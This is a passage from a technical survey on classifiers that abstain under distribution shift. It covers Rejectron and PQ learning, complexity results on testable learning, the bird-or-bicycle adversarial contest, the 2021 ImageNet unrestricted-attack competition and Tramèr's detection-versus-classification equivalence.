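But eight clusters of near copies are easy to spot, and a generative attack that produced thousands of different images would be a much harder test. SelectiveNet also did well when capital letters replaced the attacker's images, with an error of 0.81%, so seeing the test inputs mattered for the attack but not for this natural shift. Rejectron was later the main inspiration for the test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022).

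### Which rules an algorithm can learn efficiently

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the rule that disagrees most with h. This is as hard as finding the best rule for data with arbitrary errors in the labels, and for many simple classes of rules, nobody knows a fast way to do that.

Kalai and Kanade showed that an easier task, called reliable learning, is enough. A reliable learner finds a rule that almost never gives a false positive and misses only a few more positives than the best rule in the class with no false positives. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs by its predicted label. For the inputs the classifier labels 0, the algorithm mixes training inputs, which keep their true labels, with test inputs, which all get the label 1. A reliable learner trained on this mixture picks out a region with many test inputs and very few training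 inputs. The algorithm rejects that region and repeats until it finds no more large ones, then does the same for the inputs the classifier labels 1.

A small example shows why the algorithm splits the inputs first. Suppose the rules are straight lines through the centre of a plane, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. The labels of u and −u don't determine the labels of v and −v, so the algorithm should reject v and −v. But a line through the centre puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no line separates the training points from the new ones. After the split, each half contains one training point and one new point, and a line can separate them.

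Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner can serve as a reliable learner, so PQ learning is at least as hard as reliable learning. This lets them sort classes of rules by difficulty. An efficient PQ learner exists for parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. If the training data contain 110 and 011, their labels determine the label of 101, and the algorithm can reject any input whose label the data don't determine in this way. Rules that require every bit on a list to be 1 are easy for ordinary learning but harder for PQ learning. An efficient PQ learner for them would also make it possible to efficiently learn rules that are true when at least one of several such lists is satisfied, a problem theorists have worked on since 1984.

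Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, tried to avoid this difficulty by accepting or rejecting the test set as a whole. Their algorithm must accept if the training and test distributions are identical, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the test distribution. The algorithm compares averages of products of a few input coordinates between the two distributions, and rejects the test set if any differ noticeably. It runs efficiently for several classes, including halfspaces (rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary), as long as the training distribution is simple, such as a Gaussian.

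This approach can require far more computation than ordinary learning. Consider rules in which changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes a yes to a no. When inputs are d random bits, ordinary learning of these rules takes roughly 2^√d steps, but any algorithm of this kind needs roughly 2^d. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10³⁰.

Comparing averages also makes the algorithm reject test sets after tiny shifts, as Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024). For a standard normal variable, the average fourth power is 3. If one input in 10,000 has the value 20, that average rises to about 19. An attacker could get a whole test set rejected by adding a few extreme inputs. Goel and colleagues remove such outliers first. They look for a polynomial whose average square is much too large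 on the test set, and discard the inputs where that square is largest, since almost all of them are outliers. Their algorithms tolerate shifts about as large as the permitted error. The same technique gave the first PQ learners whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, again for simple training distributions.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that rejecting single inputs is as hard as rejecting a whole test set, up to polynomial factors, if the algorithm has to work for every training distribution. This holds even though rejecting single inputs seems to demand much more. An earlier result had shown that a PQ learner, which rejects single inputs, can be used to judge whole test sets. The 2026 paper proved the converse, that an algorithm that judges whole test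 sets can be used to build a PQ learner.

1. Run the algorithm that judges whole test sets. If it accepts, use its classifier and reject nothing.
2. If it rejects, it has told m test inputs apart from m training inputs. Replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time. At least one of these replacements must change the probability of acceptance by about 1/m or more, which gives a weak test for telling single inputs apart.
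3. Use the weak test to divide the inputs into smaller regions, and run the algorithm again on each.
4. Stop dividing a region when the algorithm accepts it, or when nearly all its inputs come from one of the two distributions. Reject the regions that contain almost only test inputs.

The proof also shows that, without assumptions about the training distribution, judging a whole test set is as hard as PQ learning, even for halfspaces. An efficient method would solve the problem from 1984, which was still open. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed that an algorithm can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently for any training distribution if it may ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. For images, this would mean paying people to label extra pictures that the algorithm selects.

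None of this yet gives an efficient method with a guarantee for image classifiers. Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and neural networks are much more complicated than halfspaces.

### Bird or bicycle

Two years before the work on PQ learning, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which classifiers could abstain. The contest set a stricter standard than PQ learning did, requiring that a classifier never make a confident mistake.

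- The classifier receives an image and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain".
- Attackers have the classifier's code and parameters, and may submit any image at all.
- An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image clearly shows one of the two and the classifier gives the other answer.
- The classifier may abstain on any attack image, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean images.
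- One successful attack breaks the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money.

These rules set a higher standard for label validity than the majority vote that Song and colleagues used. They also allow the classifier almost no errors. A single team could submit ten images a day for 90 days, and a classifier that was wrong on 1% of those 900 images would make nine mistakes. A PQ learner would not qualify, because it guarantees only a low error rate and needs to see the attacker's images as a batch.

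A defender could try to win the contest by labelling only images very similar to the training photographs and abstaining on the rest. If classifiers fail because attack images are unfamiliar, a strict version of this strategy should work well. If attackers kept finding mistakes among the images the classifier labelled, those misclassified images would have to be close to ordinary photographs. The contest could therefore have provided direct evidence about whether covariate shift explains these failures.

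Brown and colleagues first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks to check that the task was feasible. The main phase apparently never took place. The table shows results from their project page, giving each classifier's accuracy (in percent) on the 80% of images where it was most confident. The spatial attack shifts and rotates the image, and the last two attacks are norm-bounded.

| Classifier | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial attack | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
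|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet, no defence | 100 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet trained on bird and bicycle images, no defence | 98.8 | 74.6 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

Of the two undefended networks, the one trained on ImageNet did much better on corrupted, shifted and rotated images, but both failed almost completely against the norm-bounded attacks. This fits the other evidence that wider training data help more with natural shifts than with optimised ones, although the two networks may have differed in other ways.

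Qin and Uesato's perfect score shows that a classifier with the option to abstain can defeat these particular attacks, but not that it could withstand unrestricted ones. Brown and colleagues had expected the warm-up to attract defences that were tailored to the fixed attacks and failed against others.

In April 2020, the organisers announced that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code in Brown and colleagues' repository last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and a listing updated in December 2025 still gave that date. The project page lists no results from a main phase.

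### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A later competition did attract many attackers, but it didn't let classifiers abstain. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams. Contestants altered ImageNet photographs that the target networks had classified correctly, so the attacks were unrestricted only in the narrower sense, in which the attacker starts from a real image.

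In the first two stages, a submission's score was

100 × success rate × √(1 − FID/200) × similarity

where FID compares the altered photographs with the originals as sets, and the similarity score falls as each altered photograph moves away from its original. An FID of 38, for example, multiplies the score by 0.9. The organisers included the similarity score partly to stop contestants from submitting public images that networks were already known to get wrong, which would have been a version of the test set attack. In the final stage, five people compared each successful attack image with its original. An image earned points only if a majority thought that its meaning had not changed, and it earned more if it looked good.

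This scoring rewarded small changes. To find the smallest L∞ change that would fool the target, the winning team tried increasing bounds from 4 to 64 on a scale of 255 and stopped at the first one that fooled a separate group of networks. Its attack succeeded on 82.8% of images in the second stage and scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000 points in the final. The runner-up, with 2,114 points, concentrated its changes in fine detail that people barely notice. The winning attack was thus norm-bounded, with a bound that varied from image to image. The competition is good evidence that such attacks transfer to unseen networks, but it provides little evidence about pictures far from any known photograph.

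### Is abstaining easier than classifying?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) showed that, for norm-bounded attacks, noticing that something is wrong with an image is only slightly easier than labeling it correctly. Suppose a detector labels an ordinary image x correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or abstains. There is then a classifier that never abstains and correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

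1. Give the altered image to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use it.
2. If the detector abstains, search within ε/2 of the altered image for any image that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε from x, so the detector's label for it is correct. The search would usually take far too long, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so a detector that implies an implausibly good classifier deserves suspicion.

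For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ bound of 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Researchers later broke many of these detectors completely.

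The argument also applies to the bird-or-bicycle contest. A defence that never made a confident mistake would withstand every small change that left a bird recognisable. Tramèr's construction would turn it into a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 80% against changes half that size. People can still recognise a bird after changes much larger than 8/255, so winning the contest with such a defence would have required a major advance in ordinary robustness.

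The objection is weaker against PQ learning. Tramèr's construction requires a fixed detector that anyone can query one image at a time. Rejectron chooses what to reject only after it has the attacker's whole batch, and it guarantees few errors in that batch, not a correct decision on every image near x. The guarantee also assumes that a class of limited flexibility contains a perfect rule, which nobody has shown for photographs.

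Making ε very large does not extend the theorem to unrestricted attacks either, because Tramèr counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label of the original image. If ε is large enough to turn a bird into a bicycle, a detector that labels both images correctly counts as a failure.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector abstains whenever some image within ε/2 of the input would get a different label. Certified classifiers can approximate this quickly by abstaining whenever the certificate fails. But this detector would not reliably stop Song's attack, because a certificate can succeed on a generated image that the classifier gets wrong.
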